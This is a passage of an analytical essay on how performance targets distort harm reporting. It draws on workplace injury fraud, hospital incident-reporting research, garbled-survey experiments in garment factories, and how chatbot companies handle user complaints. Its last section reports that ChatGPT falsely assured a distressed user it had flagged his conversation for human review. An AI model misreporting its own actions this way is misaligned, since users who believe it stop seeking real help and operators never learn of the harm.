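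According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Shaw Group Safety Manager At TVA Nuclear Sites Sentenced* (2013), Cardin understated the number and severity of injuries between 2004 and 2006, and his employer collected more than $2.5 million in bonuses. The trial covered over 80 injuries, including broken bones, hernias and torn ligaments. Some workers testified that they received proper treatment late or not at all because of the fraud, and prosecutors said others became more reluctant to report injuries. Cardin denied knowing that the bonuses depended on how injuries were classified, but investigators found documents in his desk about the connection. A jury convicted him in 2012, and the judge sentenced him to 78 months in prison.

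It is less clear how far up the company the concealment went. Cardin testified that he had followed company protocol and that his superiors made the final decisions, and on appeal he conceded that nearly all the injuries should have counted. According to ENR's *Shaw Group To Pay $6 Million For Unit’s Improper Records*, his employer admitted no wrongdoing when it settled the civil case for $6.2 million. It also agreed to two years of monitoring. The conviction establishes that Cardin intended to defraud TVA, but not whether he was carrying out a policy.

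Prosecutors proved intent at the trial with medical records and testimony from injured workers, which the Network Rail reviewers did not have for most of their missing injuries. But neither case shows how often targets corrupt injury counts, because investigators looked only after someone had noticed odd figures. Reliable Plant's *OSHA fines maintenance company at TVA plants $191K* reports that TVA officials had spotted discrepancies in the contractor's injury log. Companies that hide injuries more skilfully may never face an inquiry, and most companies that have targets and keep honest records won't face one either.

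The penalties in the TVA case also show how hard it can be to make concealment unprofitable. In January 2007 OSHA (2007), the federal workplace safety agency, proposed fines of about $191,000 for the missing records. That was less than 8% of the $2.5 million in bonuses, so a company facing only these fines would have profited even if it was certain to be caught. With a $6.2 million settlement, hiding the injuries is still profitable on average if the chance of being caught is below about 40%. This leaves out legal fees, lost contracts and the risk of prison for staff, which all make hiding less attractive. But proving the case against Cardin took a six-year investigation, over 500,000 documents and hundreds of interviews, and few companies would expect that much scrutiny of their injury logs.

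## Surveys and fieldwork on why people report, and on just culture

Surveys and fieldwork cover ordinary workplaces, which inquiries do not, and most of this research comes from hospitals. Hospital staff give many reasons for not reporting harm, and most of those reasons would exist even if nobody were scored on the number of reports.

### What staff say stops them

*Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* (Archer, Hull and colleagues, 2017) combined 110 studies published between 1980 and 2014, with more than 29,700 participants. Most of the studies used questionnaires. The reviewers found 748 mentions of things that discouraged health workers from reporting, and sorted them into nine groups.

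| What discourages reporting | Mentions | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of consequences | 161 | Lawsuits, blame, the judgement of colleagues |
| The reporting process | 110 | Long or complicated forms, no anonymity |
| The kind of incident | 92 | Little or no harm, or too common to seem worth reporting |
| The reporter's attitudes and habits | 89 | Seeing no value in reporting, forgetting |
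| Lack of knowledge | 84 | Not knowing how to report or what counts |
| Working conditions | 80 | Too much work, no free computer |
| The organisation | 76 | No feedback, no culture of reporting |
| The team | 33 | Strained relationships, seniors who advise against reporting |
| Professional ethics | 23 | Thinking that reporting is someone else's job |

Fear is mentioned most often, but the tally is a rough guide to what matters most. A study that mentioned fear five times added five to the total, and the reviewers did not weight studies by quality. Researchers who expect staff to be afraid will also ask more questions about fear. Still, almost four-fifths of the mentions concern something else. Only five mentions concern deliberate concealment, though people who conceal harm are unlikely to admit it in a questionnaire.

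Fear of lawsuits doesn't always reduce reporting. It came up in studies 30 times as a reason not to report, 8 times as a reason to report, and 4 times as making no difference. Some staff may file a report to protect themselves, because an incident that comes out later looks worse if nobody wrote it down.

More recent surveys of nurses found similar results. Smit and Peddle (2025), in *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, reviewed 16 studies from 2019 to 2024 with 3,782 nurses, half of them from Iran, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. In a study at a Saudi cancer hospital, 64% of nurses worried about legal action if they reported an error, and 55% worried about disciplinary action. Only 25% said colleagues blamed people who made errors. Nurses may therefore fear more punishment than they see, although one widely known dismissal can frighten a whole ward.

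The same review shows why researchers should not simply trust nurses' stated intentions. In the Saudi study, 84% said they would not hide an error out of self-interest. But in a survey at seven Iranian hospitals, about half the nurses had experienced an adverse event, and 71% of those had not reported it. The surveys covered different nurses in different countries, so the gap between the figures doesn't measure dishonesty. Smit and Peddle warn that surveys of this kind depend on memory and probably overstate good behaviour.

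Many nurses did not know what to report or how. In a Jordanian study, 47% were not confident about what counts as a medication error, and about half thought they should report an error only if it was serious. In an Ethiopian study, 43% did not know where to find the form or how to submit it. Similarly, the most common reason American hospitals gave federal inspectors for not reporting an event was that staff had not regarded it as harm.

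Others had tried reporting and given up. South Korean nurses who had written detailed reports of near misses told an interviewer that nobody replied, and they came to see such reports as meaningless. Koskiniemi, Syyrilä and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software*, collected similar complaints in Finland. Staff wrote that nobody at work discussed the reports, or that discussion turned into blame, and that nothing changed afterwards. Managers who handled the reports described other problems, including slow software and a form with room for only two medicines. These comments come from 117 of 755 respondents, so they show which problems can occur but not how common they are.

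### Which barriers a score would worsen

Scoring operators on harm reports would most directly increase staff's fear of reporting, because managers would have more reason to retaliate. Senior colleagues would also have more reason to advise against reporting. Unclear definitions would become more dangerous too, because staff who are unsure whether an event counts could decide in the team's favour without feeling that they had lied.

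Long forms and busy wards discourage reporting, and because they come from poor design and short staffing, removing the score would not fix them. But scoring takes away a manager's reason to fix them, because a team that wants fewer reports can leave a slow form as it is without having to hide anything.

Organisations can also fear for their reputation when they have no official score. Indonesia set up a national reporting system in 2005 and does not publish the results. Dhamanti, Leggat and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 people at hospitals, government departments and independent bodies for *Factors contributing to under-reporting of patient safety incidents in Indonesia*. None of the three hospitals in the study had ever sent a report to the national system, and one hospital employee suggested that the hospitals feared a bad reputation if they had many cases. Nationally, only 12% of hospitals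 reported anything in 2019. Fear was one of several explanations. Hospitals also received no feedback, and a representative of the hospital association said they often asked "what's in it for us if we report?"

### Better-led units with more recorded errors

If openness raises the capture rate, a well-run team could have a worse count than a badly run one. Edmondson (1996) expected the opposite but found this pattern in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*. For six months, investigators looked for drug errors in eight randomly chosen units at two teaching hospitals. They read charts and visited the units every day, and collected confidential written reports. They found 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, depending on the unit. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a questionnaire about how their unit worked.

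Units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching highly had more recorded errors. The correlation was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Either these units made more mistakes, or their staff were more willing to reveal them.

Edmondson favoured willingness to report as the explanation, and three pieces of evidence support this. Errors known only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with coaching, compared with 0.31 for errors that also turned up in charts. If well-led units had really made more errors, the charts should have shown it too. Drug reactions that involved no error were unrelated to leadership, which makes it less likely that well-led units just had sicker patients. A second researcher, who had not seen the error figures or the questionnaires, observed all eight units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. This ranking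 closely matched the error rates, with one unit out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient described feeling "on trial".

But with only eight units, the difference between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be chance, and the questionnaire's measure of willingness to report was not significantly related to the error rate. Edmondson acknowledges that actual and detected errors are "confounded inextricably" in these data. The study is a good reason to doubt that the unit with the fewest reports is the safest, but it doesn't establish that open units harm fewer patients.

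Vogus and Sutcliffe surveyed 1,685 nurses in 125 American hospital units about their team's safety habits. Units with better habits reported fewer medication errors and falls, which Vogus and Sutcliffe took as evidence that good habits protect patients. This need not contradict Edmondson, because a good team may both prevent errors and report a larger share of those that remain. Its count drops if prevention outweighs the extra reporting. Reported falls are better evidence of safety than reported medication errors, since hospital staff rarely miss a fall.

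A Belgian study of 54 nursing teams came closer to showing what a manager can change. Researchers surveyed the teams and examined their error reporting six months later, according to Infection Control Today's *Patient Safety Improves When Leaders Walk the Safety Talk*. Nurses were more likely to report errors if they felt safe admitting them to their supervisors, according to Relias Media's *Nurses speak up when they feel safe, study says*. When head nurses followed the safety rules they preached, their staff also didn't have to choose between following the rules and speaking up.

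### Report rates in English hospitals

Researchers looked for the same pattern on a larger scale using England's national reporting system, which began collecting incidents from acute hospitals in November 2003. Hutchinson, Young and colleagues (2009), in *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data*, found that hospitals with more reports also had better safety culture results in the national staff survey and better risk-management ratings from the authority that handles negligence claims. The link between reporting and the survey results is partly circular because the survey asked about incident reporting itself, but the risk ratings came from outside the hospitals.

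High-reporting hospitals also had a smaller share of slips, trips and falls among their reports. If one hospital files 1,000 reports and another files 600, and each total includes 300 falls, then falls make up 30% of the first hospital's reports and 50% of the second's. Because falls are hard to overlook, the second hospital may be missing other kinds of harm. Comparing the share of falls resembles the check on Network Rail's injury ratio and has the same weakness, because a hospital with many frail patients will have more falls even if it reports honestly.

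Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, advise against using report rates to judge hospitals at all, even to reward those that report more. By then the reporting system was receiving about a million reports a year, and the hospital regulator was already looking at the rates. In data for 2011, the researchers found no significant link between a hospital's report rate and its death rate or its patients' satisfaction. Most hospital deaths result from illness, not error, so the missing link with deaths is only weak evidence against ranking hospitals by their reports, but it doesn't support doing so.

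Culture explained little of the variation between hospitals. The highest correlation with any staff-survey answer was 0.26, for staff who said their hospital encouraged reporting. That would account for about 7% of the differences in rank. The paper's tables do not support the statement in its summary that high-reporting hospitals faced fewer negligence claims. The link between total reports and claims could be due to chance, and hospitals with more claims had more reports of actual harm.

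Extreme report rates are easier to interpret. The National Patient Safety Agency's *Quarterly Data Summary* (2009) lists 22 English health service organisations, 6% of the total, that reported no incidents in a quarter. A regulator could reasonably visit them, since unreported incidents are a likelier explanation than perfect care. Going further and rewarding volume would encourage staff to file trivial reports, much as heavy fines encouraged banks to report innocent payments.

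Training staff to recognise and report harm can make a careful organisation look dangerous. When dialysis centres in the Swiss canton of Vaud each trained a nurse to recognise and report infections, reported infections rose from 16 in 2013 to 54 in 2014, with about the same number of treatments. *Bloodstream infections and local access site infection surveillance program in hemodialysis* attributes the rise to better reporting. Most of it came from local infections that had been hard to detect before, but bloodstream infections also rose, from 12 to 30, so some of the increase may have been real.

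### Counting infections in intensive care

Counts can differ for reasons unrelated to fear or openness. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2012) studied an English programme that asked intensive care units to submit monthly figures on bloodstream infections from central lines. They spent about 855 hours observing 17 units and held 122 interviews. All units had the same written definitions, but nobody could fairly compare their numbers.

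The definitions left room for judgement. Dixon-Woods (2013) explains in *What counts?* that a unit could count an infection as "catheter-related" only if blood from the line and blood from elsewhere in the body contained the same microbe. Many laboratories were not equipped for that test, so most units reported "catheter-associated" infections, which needed one positive sample and a doctor's opinion that the line was the source. Doctors varied in how many samples they sent to the laboratory, and a unit that tested less would find fewer infections.

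Units also disagreed about which patients to include. Some left out patients at low risk, such as those who had a line for only a few hours after heart surgery, while others left out unusual patients with several lines. In a hypothetical unit of 100 patients, 50 are at low risk and get no infections, 40 are ordinary and get two between them, and 10 are complicated and also get two. For the same care, the unit's infection rate is 4% if it counts everyone, 8% if it leaves out the low-risk patients, and about 2% if it leaves out the complicated ones.

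Dixon-Woods and colleagues concluded that the variation was "largely artless rather than artful", and that deliberate manipulation played little or no part. This is stronger evidence than a questionnaire because the researchers watched staff decide what to count, although staff may have behaved better with an observer present. The programme also aimed to reduce infections, whereas American hospitals could lose money over similar figures. The fieldwork shows that honest staff can produce misleading counts, but not how the same staff would count if their pay depended on the result.

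Doctors would treat a patient for a suspected line infection but wanted better evidence before reporting it outside the hospital, according to Infection Control Today's *Research Highlights Variable Methods of Reporting Central Line Infections* (2012). Some patients were therefore treated for infections that were left out of the figures. This caution falls between honest variation and cheating. A doctor can defend it, but it lowers the capture rate just as concealment does. An AI company's staff could likewise fix a chatbot after a plausible complaint but decline to record the complaint as harm until they had proof.

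Staff also deal with many problems without recording them. Tarrant, Leslie and colleagues (2017) observed 19 English intensive care units for over 900 hours and saw staff routinely challenge one another about poor practice on the spot. Correcting a colleague directly can protect the next patient better than filing a report, although nobody outside the unit will learn from it. A team can therefore have few reports because its members correct each other or because they keep quiet about problems.

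### How just culture sorts behaviour

Hospitals most often respond to fear of reporting with just culture, a rule that protects people who make honest errors but not those who act recklessly or wilfully. The psychologist James Reason included it in an influential account of safety culture in the 1990s. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who had worked in aviation safety, then adapted the idea for American hospitals. In *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"*, Marx (2001) rejects both punishing every mistake and promising never to punish anyone, and asks managers to decide in advance which conduct they will discipline.

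Two of Marx's invented cases illustrate this. In one, a hospital worker draws blood from a patient early in the morning. The bright lights annoy the patient, so the worker quickly turns them off and labels the tubes at the nurses' station, although the rules require labeling at the bedside. She labels another patient's tube by mistake, and her patient later has a bad reaction to a transfusion. In the other case, a technologist who dislikes her supervisor forges a colleague's initials to skip a required second check. The blood is correct and nobody is hurt.

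A hospital that disciplines staff by outcome would punish the first worker and might ignore the second. Marx does the reverse, because the first worker broke a rule without thinking she was taking a serious risk, while the second, a technologist, knowingly removed a safeguard. Marx also asks what the first worker would have told investigators if breaking a rule meant punishment. She might have said that she followed the procedure and had no idea how the tubes got mixed up, and the hospital would not have learned why staff label tubes in the wrong place.

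In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), Marx sorts behaviour into three kinds. Human error is an unintended slip, and the remedy is usually to redesign the work. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut the person believes is safe or justified, such as not checking a familiar patient's identity, and calls for coaching. Reckless behaviour means choosing to put others in harm's way, and Marx thinks punishment is appropriate even if no harm follows.

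### Whether just culture raises reporting

Just culture has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. Smit and Peddle say in their introduction that it increases reporting, but most of the studies they reviewed surveyed nurses at a single point in time. Nurses who felt that managers supported them reported more events. Support may have encouraged them to report, or managers may be friendlier to nurses who report. Archer and colleagues counted 22 mentions of non-punitive policies as a help to reporting, compared with 29 for feedback. They left out studies of attempts to improve reporting, so their review cannot show what happens when a hospital adopts a non-punitive policy.

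Howell and colleagues found slightly lower report rates at English hospitals where more staff said that management punished people involved in incidents (a correlation of −0.18). But report rates were not significantly correlated with whether staff thought the hospital treated such people fairly (0.07), which is closer to the aim of just culture. Air traffic controllers' error reports in the United States and incident reports in Denmark both rose after staff gained protection, but other changes at the time could explain much of either increase.

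One likely reason for weak results is that adopting a policy doesn't always change what managers do. ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior* describes leaders who can define the three categories correctly while their personnel rules still punish people unjustly. Another likely reason is that staff respond more to their own manager than to the hospital. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, Edmondson calls the climate for discussing errors "very much a local phenomenon", which can differ between wards in one building. A hospital-wide average would hide these differences, and an evaluation that compares whole hospitals could hide them too.

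Just culture protects an individual who reports an honest error, but when reports are scored, the team still loses a point for each one. A support agent at an AI company could be safe from punishment and still know that each harm report costs colleagues part of their bonus.

### Who draws the line

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has written a book on just culture, argues that the line between error and recklessness is a judgement someone makes, usually after the event and knowing the outcome, rather than a property of the act itself. That person is often a manager with an interest in blaming a subordinate rather than the way the work was organised. Dekker therefore thinks it matters more who draws the line than where they draw it. Staff who don't trust that person will keep quiet whatever the policy says.

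Marx's own examples lend some support to this criticism. In the 2007 interview, he says that what counts as reckless ultimately depends on local culture. Anyone would call a surgeon reckless for operating without scrubbing. But doctors on their rounds followed the hand-washing rules only about half the time, and hospitals tolerated this, though an outsider might find it just as reckless. Marx also found that hospital staff applied very different standards to doctors and nurses who didn't wash their hands, and that they judged people more harshly when a patient had been hurt.

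Defenders of just culture can answer that abolishing the line is unrealistic. Few patients would accept a hospital that promised not to discipline a technologist for forging safety checks. Without agreed categories, managers would still judge staff, but less consistently. PSNet's *Making Just Culture a Reality*, an account of how a Minnesota health system adopted just culture, describes staff frustrated by leaders' decisions that seemed irrational. Reason's approach also includes a partial safeguard, a test of whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same in that situation. Involving peers in that judgment makes it harder for one manager to pick a scapegoat, though peers may excuse a bad habit they share.

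Dekker prefers a restorative approach, which starts by asking who was hurt, what they need and who is obliged to provide it. This puts less emphasis on blame and gives the injured person a part in the process. But somebody still has to decide who owes what, so Dekker's objection about who holds that power still applies. It is most serious where the person who judges an employee is also scored on harm reports. Such a manager could call an employee reckless to show that the product was not at fault, and everyone else on the team would learn not to report. Someone outside the scored team should therefore judge the employee's conduct.

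### Why users are not like nurses

Nearly all of this research concerns employees. The Finnish survey, for example, left out patients and their families. Users of an AI product have less to fear from reporting than nurses do, because the operator doesn't employ them and can't give them worse shifts. They may still be embarrassed, especially if a report means letting strangers read an intimate conversation, and someone attached to a companion chatbot may worry about losing it.

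Users also see much less than staff. A nurse knows the correct dose, can read the patient's chart and has seen how other patients responded, while a chatbot user sees one conversation. If a chatbot tells a thousand people to ignore a worrying symptom, each of them sees only one piece of plausible advice. Someone whose cancer is diagnosed six months late may never connect the delay with that advice, and so never report it.

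Training is also harder to arrange for users. In the Ethiopian study that Smit and Peddle reviewed, nurses who had received training were almost three times as likely to submit reports as those who had not. An operator can't put its users through a course, and many will report once at most, so it has only a few words next to a button to explain what counts as harm. A scored operator could lower its count by making that explanation vague, without having to frighten users.

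A promise not to punish honest error therefore does little for most users. It matters more to the operator's support agents and engineers, who could lose their jobs. They can also compare many conversations and recognise patterns that no single user could see.

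## Experiments on getting honest reports from people who fear the consequences

An employee who has seen a manager bury harm reports has reason to fear reporting it, because the manager may find out who did. VoxDev, an economics site, cites research in which people who reported violence by a colleague earned less for at least five years, although the violence itself may have caused part of the loss. A confidential channel offers limited protection, because an investigation can reveal that someone complained. Economists have tested whether asking differently makes people in this position more willing to answer honestly.

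### Direct questions, dice and hard garbling

The simplest method is to ask people directly whether something happened, but anyone who answers "yes" has to trust everyone who might ever see the answer.

In 1965 Stanley Warner proposed a method called randomised response. In one version, each respondent rolls a die out of the interviewer's sight. Anyone who rolls 1 or 2 says "yes" whatever the truth is, and everyone else answers honestly. A "yes" then doesn't prove that the person's true answer is "yes", but the researcher knows how many "yes" answers to expect from the die and can subtract them.

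Randomised response can fail because respondents control their own answers. Suppose a worker has no complaint about her supervisor but rolls a 1, which means she should say "yes". Doing so does her no good and might anger the supervisor, so a cautious worker says "no". If many workers do the same, fewer "yes" answers come from the die, and each one looks more like a real complaint. More workers then ignore the die, until saying "yes" is as dangerous as it would be under direct questioning. In theory, randomised response is therefore no better than a direct question when respondents act strategically. Disobedience also makes the usual correction unreliable. If 5% of workers say "yes" because they have a complaint and everyone else says "no" whatever they roll, the correction gives an estimate of −42.5%.

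With hard garbling, the survey system adds the randomness instead of having respondents roll a die. It records every "yes" as "yes" and changes a random share of "no" answers to "yes". Some complaints will therefore appear in the records even if every worker says "no", so a worker who does complain can still deny it, whatever the others answer. Because a "no" may be recorded as a complaint, saying "no" also becomes slightly less safe. That reduces the advantage of keeping quiet, much as unprompted inspections do in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model of retaliation.

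### Recovering the true share

Call the share of people who really answer "yes" s, the share of "no" answers that the system changes g, and the share of "yes" answers in the records r. The records contain all the real "yes" answers plus a share g of the others:

r = s + g(1 − s)

Rearranging gives the estimator:

**s = (r − g)/(1 − g)**

Suppose a company surveys 1,000 people with g set at 20%, and the records show 260 "yes" answers, so r is 26%. Then s is (0.26 − 0.20)/0.80, or 7.5%. That means 75 people said "yes", and the system changed 185 of the other 925 answers from "no" to "yes". A manager who saw a "yes" next to someone's name would know only that there was a 29% chance (75 in 260) of a real complaint. If the system changed just 1% of "no" answers, the chance would be 89%, and people who complained would have little protection.

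This protection makes the results less precise. In a team of 40 where three people say "yes", the true share is again 7.5%. If the system makes a separate random draw for each "no", the estimate will typically be off by seven or eight percentage points, which is too much to judge one team. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) uses a variant called blocked garbling. For this team, the system would choose exactly eight people in advance and record "yes" for them whatever they answered. Chance then affects only how many of the eight would have said "yes" anyway, and by the paper's formula the typical error falls to about two points. But this variant protects respondents less, because anyone who knows the rule and sees 11 "yes" answers can tell that at least three people complained.

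### Laboratory results

Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, compared direct questions, randomised response and hard garbling in laboratory experiments that recreated the fear of retaliation. Hard garbling drew out more information than direct questions, as theory predicted. Theory also predicted that randomised response would do no better than direct questions, but it worked much better than that. Participants also made some false accusations, which caused a small but persistent bias in the estimates of how much each method helped. A standard model in which players don't always choose their best move can explain both departures from the theory.

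When participants in additional experiments could learn from other people's experience, their behaviour converged on the theory's predictions. Someone who answers a company survey once may obey the die because the instructions say so, but colleagues who answer every quarter can compare notes and work out that "no" is always safer. In the 2019 version of the paper, Chassang and Zehnder conclude that organisations can't use randomised response systematically, but that hard garbling should keep working.

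Field evidence on randomised response is mixed. Boudreau and colleagues cite one study in which it outperformed direct questions in large one-off surveys, and another in which many respondents ignored the instructions and gave the least sensitive answer.

### Two garment factories in Bangladesh

Boudreau and colleagues were the first to use hard garbling outside the laboratory. They worked with a clothing manufacturer that had about 25,000 workers and wanted to learn how its supervisors treated them. The trial, registered as *Survey Design for Sensitive Information in Organizations*, took place in autumn 2021. Interviewers from a Bangladeshi research institute phoned 2,245 workers at two factories outside working hours. They asked whether the worker's supervisor had made threats, used physical violence or committed sexual harassment in the past year. For each of these three behaviors, they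 read out a list of examples, and the worker gave a single "yes" or "no" for the whole list. About four-fifths of the workers were women, and more than 90% of the managers were men.

The researchers randomly assigned workers to direct questions or to hard garbling at a rate of 20%. They also varied whether the interviewer first chatted about family and hobbies to build rapport, and whether the survey asked for the worker's team and supervisor. Because assignment was random, the groups should have experienced about the same amount of harassment, so any difference in their reports beyond chance comes from how the researchers asked.

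Hard garbling raised reports of physical harassment by 290% from a base of 1.5%, sexual harassment by 271% from 1.8%, and threats by 45% from 9.9%. Columbia Business School's *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023) summarises an earlier version of the paper, which gives 288%, 269% and 46%. A 2025 conference abstract by the same team, Gonzalez-Torres and colleagues, gives the newer figures.

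The two largest percentage increases are so large in large part because the starting rates were very low. The comparison group had roughly 400 workers, so 1.5% of it is about six people, and three more complaints there would have brought the 290% increase below 200%. In percentage points, all three increases are between 4.4 and 4.8, but these estimates are uncertain. The paper replaced the method the team had specified in advance with one that gives smaller standard errors, and it gives a sound reason for the change. With the original method, which Boudreau and colleagues used in slides from 2024, the plausible range for each increase runs from 1 point or less to more than 8.

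The next table pools all workers who got each type of question. The first column is an estimate of what the company could have learned from its own complaint channels. It is based on how many of the workers who disclosed harassment when asked directly said they had also reported it internally.

| Share of workers reporting | Company's own channels | Direct questions | Hard garbling |
|---|---|---|---|
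| Threats | 3.7% | 8.7% | 13.5% |
| Physical harassment | 1.0% | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.9% | 2.8% | 7.7% |

If the last column is accurate, direct questions captured about a third of the physical harassment, and the company's own channels about a sixth. The true capture rates would be lower if some victims kept quiet even under garbling, and higher if some workers made false accusations. Nobody had a second record of the harassment to check these rates against. The researchers did check whether ambitious workers were using garbling to bring down their supervisors. They found that garbling had no consistently larger effect among workers with enough schooling to be promoted, which is mildly reassuring.

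Neither building rapport nor leaving out team names significantly increased reports, though neither estimate is precise enough to rule out a moderate benefit. Companies often call a survey anonymous just because it doesn't ask for names, so the weak result for team names is a useful warning that this may not be enough. Building rapport may have encouraged women to report and discouraged men, perhaps because all the interviewers were women. Both steps may also work better with hard garbling, though the evidence for this was statistically significant only for threats.

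Garbled answers can also show how widely a problem is spread. The researchers estimated that 40% of the 112 teams had at least one worker who reported sexual harassment, and that only 8% of those teams had a second. They conclude that victims are often isolated, and that a company that waits for two complainants before acting may miss most cases. But these estimates used only about seven workers per team, while the average team had 53. At a rate of 7.7%, a team of 53 would have about four victims, so a company that heard from whole teams might find that few victims were alone.

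### Deniability or reassurance?

The garbling script explained the lottery but also included assurances that the system made it safe to report an issue and that workers' answers were "fully protected with us". Both groups heard a promise of confidentiality at the start, but only the garbling group heard these assurances. Workers in that group may have responded to them rather than to the deniability.

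Two checks count against this. After the harassment questions, the interviewers asked everyone directly whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. Workers in the garbling group were no more likely to say "yes", so the script doesn't seem to have made them more trusting in general. About 91% of that group answered both comprehension questions about garbling correctly. When the researchers counted the rest as having said "no", the increases shrank to between 3.6 and 3.8 points but remained statistically significant. Still, a complaint about leave is much less sensitive than one about sexual harassment, and the researchers concede they can't settle the matter.

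Their follow-up should come closer. In *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2025) plan to survey 5,377 workers at three to five factories, with more closely matched scripts. Some workers will get direct questions, some garbling at 20% and some garbling at 1%. If workers care how much cover they get, the 20% rate should produce more reports than the 1% rate. Equal numbers would be harder to interpret, because workers may value any deniability, however little, or may expect that a supervisor who saw a leaked answer wouldn't know the rate.

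The plan also includes a test for false "yes" answers, in which interviewers will ask whether an accident has killed anyone at the factory and the researchers can compare the answers with newspaper reports. The plan mentions a separate community survey and a pilot in which hard garbling again increased reports of harassment. Boudreau's registry entry for the new trial, last updated in January 2026, gives an end date of March 2026 and contains no results.

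### Asking staff at an AI company

These experiments test the effects of fear of retaliation, not of performance targets. No supervisor in the Bangladeshi factories lost a bonus because of the survey, and executives received only overall figures, so the experiments provide no evidence on whether scored teams hide or reclassify harm reports. Hard garbling can at best help an outsider discover that managers are suppressing reports, but it does not remove their reason for doing so.

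An auditor could use this method to ask support agents and engineers at an AI operator whether a manager had discouraged them from accepting or passing on a harm report in the past six months. The method fits because the question has a yes-or-no answer, staff could lose their jobs for answering honestly, and the auditor needs only a total. If 7.5% of one large division said yes and almost nobody in another did, the auditor would know which division's support logs to read first.

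Staff would also have to believe that the auditor garbled their answers, since they couldn't see it happen. Even in Bangladesh, the researchers discarded one interviewer's 101 interviews because the interviewer hadn't followed the procedure for entering answers. An outside organisation that repeats the survey can earn trust over time. For a one-off survey by a body that staff don't know, Boudreau and colleagues think randomised response may be preferable despite its faults, because respondents control the die.

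Hard garbling does not suit harm reports from users. The operator needs to know what the chatbot said and how to reach the person, and no system can supply a transcript for a complaint that it made up. If an operator garbled user reports at the rate in the earlier example, its staff would work through 260 reports to find 75 real ones, some of which might be urgent. Users also have less reason than employees to fear retaliation, so garbling would bring little benefit.

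Because answers from staff are noisy, the response to them should also be mild. Boudreau and colleagues suggest training a manager or reviewing their work more thoroughly, but not dismissing them. At an AI operator, a review could mean checking a random sample of the complaints that the manager's team rejected.

According to the 2024 slides, the garment manufacturer hoped to eventually collect such feedback continuously and link it to managers' incentives. Managers would then be scored on the survey's count of complaints. The slides list two risks: supervisors might respond to garbling with harsher retaliation, and workers might start to accuse supervisors who had behaved well. Either response would make a change in the number of complaints hard to interpret. In a small team, a manager's bonus could also depend more on the lottery than on the manager's conduct.

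## What happens to user reports at chatbot and social-media companies

Outsiders know about user reports at AI companies mostly from leaked documents, interviews with employees, regulators' cases and a few users who shared their correspondence. In these sources, reports may go unaddressed because the company has no working channel, because nobody reads them in time, or because someone restricted the channel when the number of reports counted against them. Scoring causes only the last problem, so dropping a target would do little for a company with too few people to read its reports. At OpenAI, the evidence points mainly to missing channels and slow reading. The clearest case of a company restricting a channel is Facebook.

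### Complaining to the chatbot

Chatbot users can complain to the chatbot itself, as Allan Brooks did. Adler (2025) quotes the replies he got in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. ChatGPT told Brooks that signs of distress "automatically" set off a critical flag inside OpenAI, and that it had also raised one manually. When Brooks asked for an update a few hours later, it described the conversation as a "high-severity incident" awaiting human review. ChatGPT can't request a review or see whether OpenAI's systems have flagged a conversation, so it had no basis for these claims.

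The claim about automatic flags could still have been partly true. Adler found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. So OpenAI had software that could recognise the problem, but this doesn't show that the company was running it on Brooks's conversation at the time, or that anyone saw the results.

A chatbot's false promise to pass on a complaint can do more damage than a missing report button, even if nobody at OpenAI intended it. If half of the people with a complaint told the chatbot first, and half of those believed its assurances and stopped there, a quarter of all complaints would never reach the support desk. Adler mentions another distressed user, who had believed that ChatGPT was passing messages to OpenAI's executives and who died by suicide in a confrontation with police in April 2025.

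Adler recommends giving the chatbot an up-to-date list of its own features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. This would stop the false promises, but users would still have to find a channel that works. According to the text Gizmodo published, the mother in Utah who complained to the Federal Trade Commission about her son's delusions had not contacted OpenAI because she couldn't find a phone number. OpenAI did have a support address, which Brooks found, but an address on a help page may not help someone who expects to telephone.

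OpenAI's own records would not include harm reports like hers. These complaints don't show how common the problem is, since people who write to a federal agency are unusually persistent, and some may have written to the company too.

### Messages that reached OpenAI

The first personal reply to Brooks's emails offered only advice on settings. Brooks answered that the email was "a serious report of psychological harm" and asked for the Trust & Safety or legal team. The next reply was a general message about why chatbots make things up, with advice to click the thumbs-down icon on bad answers. Brooks wrote again and attached files of excerpts, but still got no response to the details.

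Adler is fairly sympathetic to the support staff, because many of them are not equipped to deal with a user in crisis and OpenAI receives an enormous number of questions. On that account, the problem would be a shortage of trained readers. But staff judged on how quickly they closed cases would send much the same replies, and the correspondence can't rule out that explanation. Adler doesn't say how OpenAI measured its support agents.

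CCDH's test is similarly ambiguous. The only reply to its 20 reports came after seven days and didn't identify which report it was answering, discuss the harmful content or offer a next step. The researchers had selected the form's category for violence and self-harm, so the reports weren't misfiled. But all 20 came from one account on one day, and OpenAI may have handled them as a single case, which would make one reply less surprising.

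Some users have reached a company's leadership directly and had their messages read promptly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe a wave of strange emails that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received in March 2025. Altman forwarded the emails to a few senior colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the reporters that this "got it on our radar".

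But the senders wrote that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Anyone sorting the emails into praise and complaints would have counted most of them as praise. When users have lost insight into their condition, the evidence of harm may be in a message of thanks, which a count of complaints would miss even if the company had no wish to hide anything.

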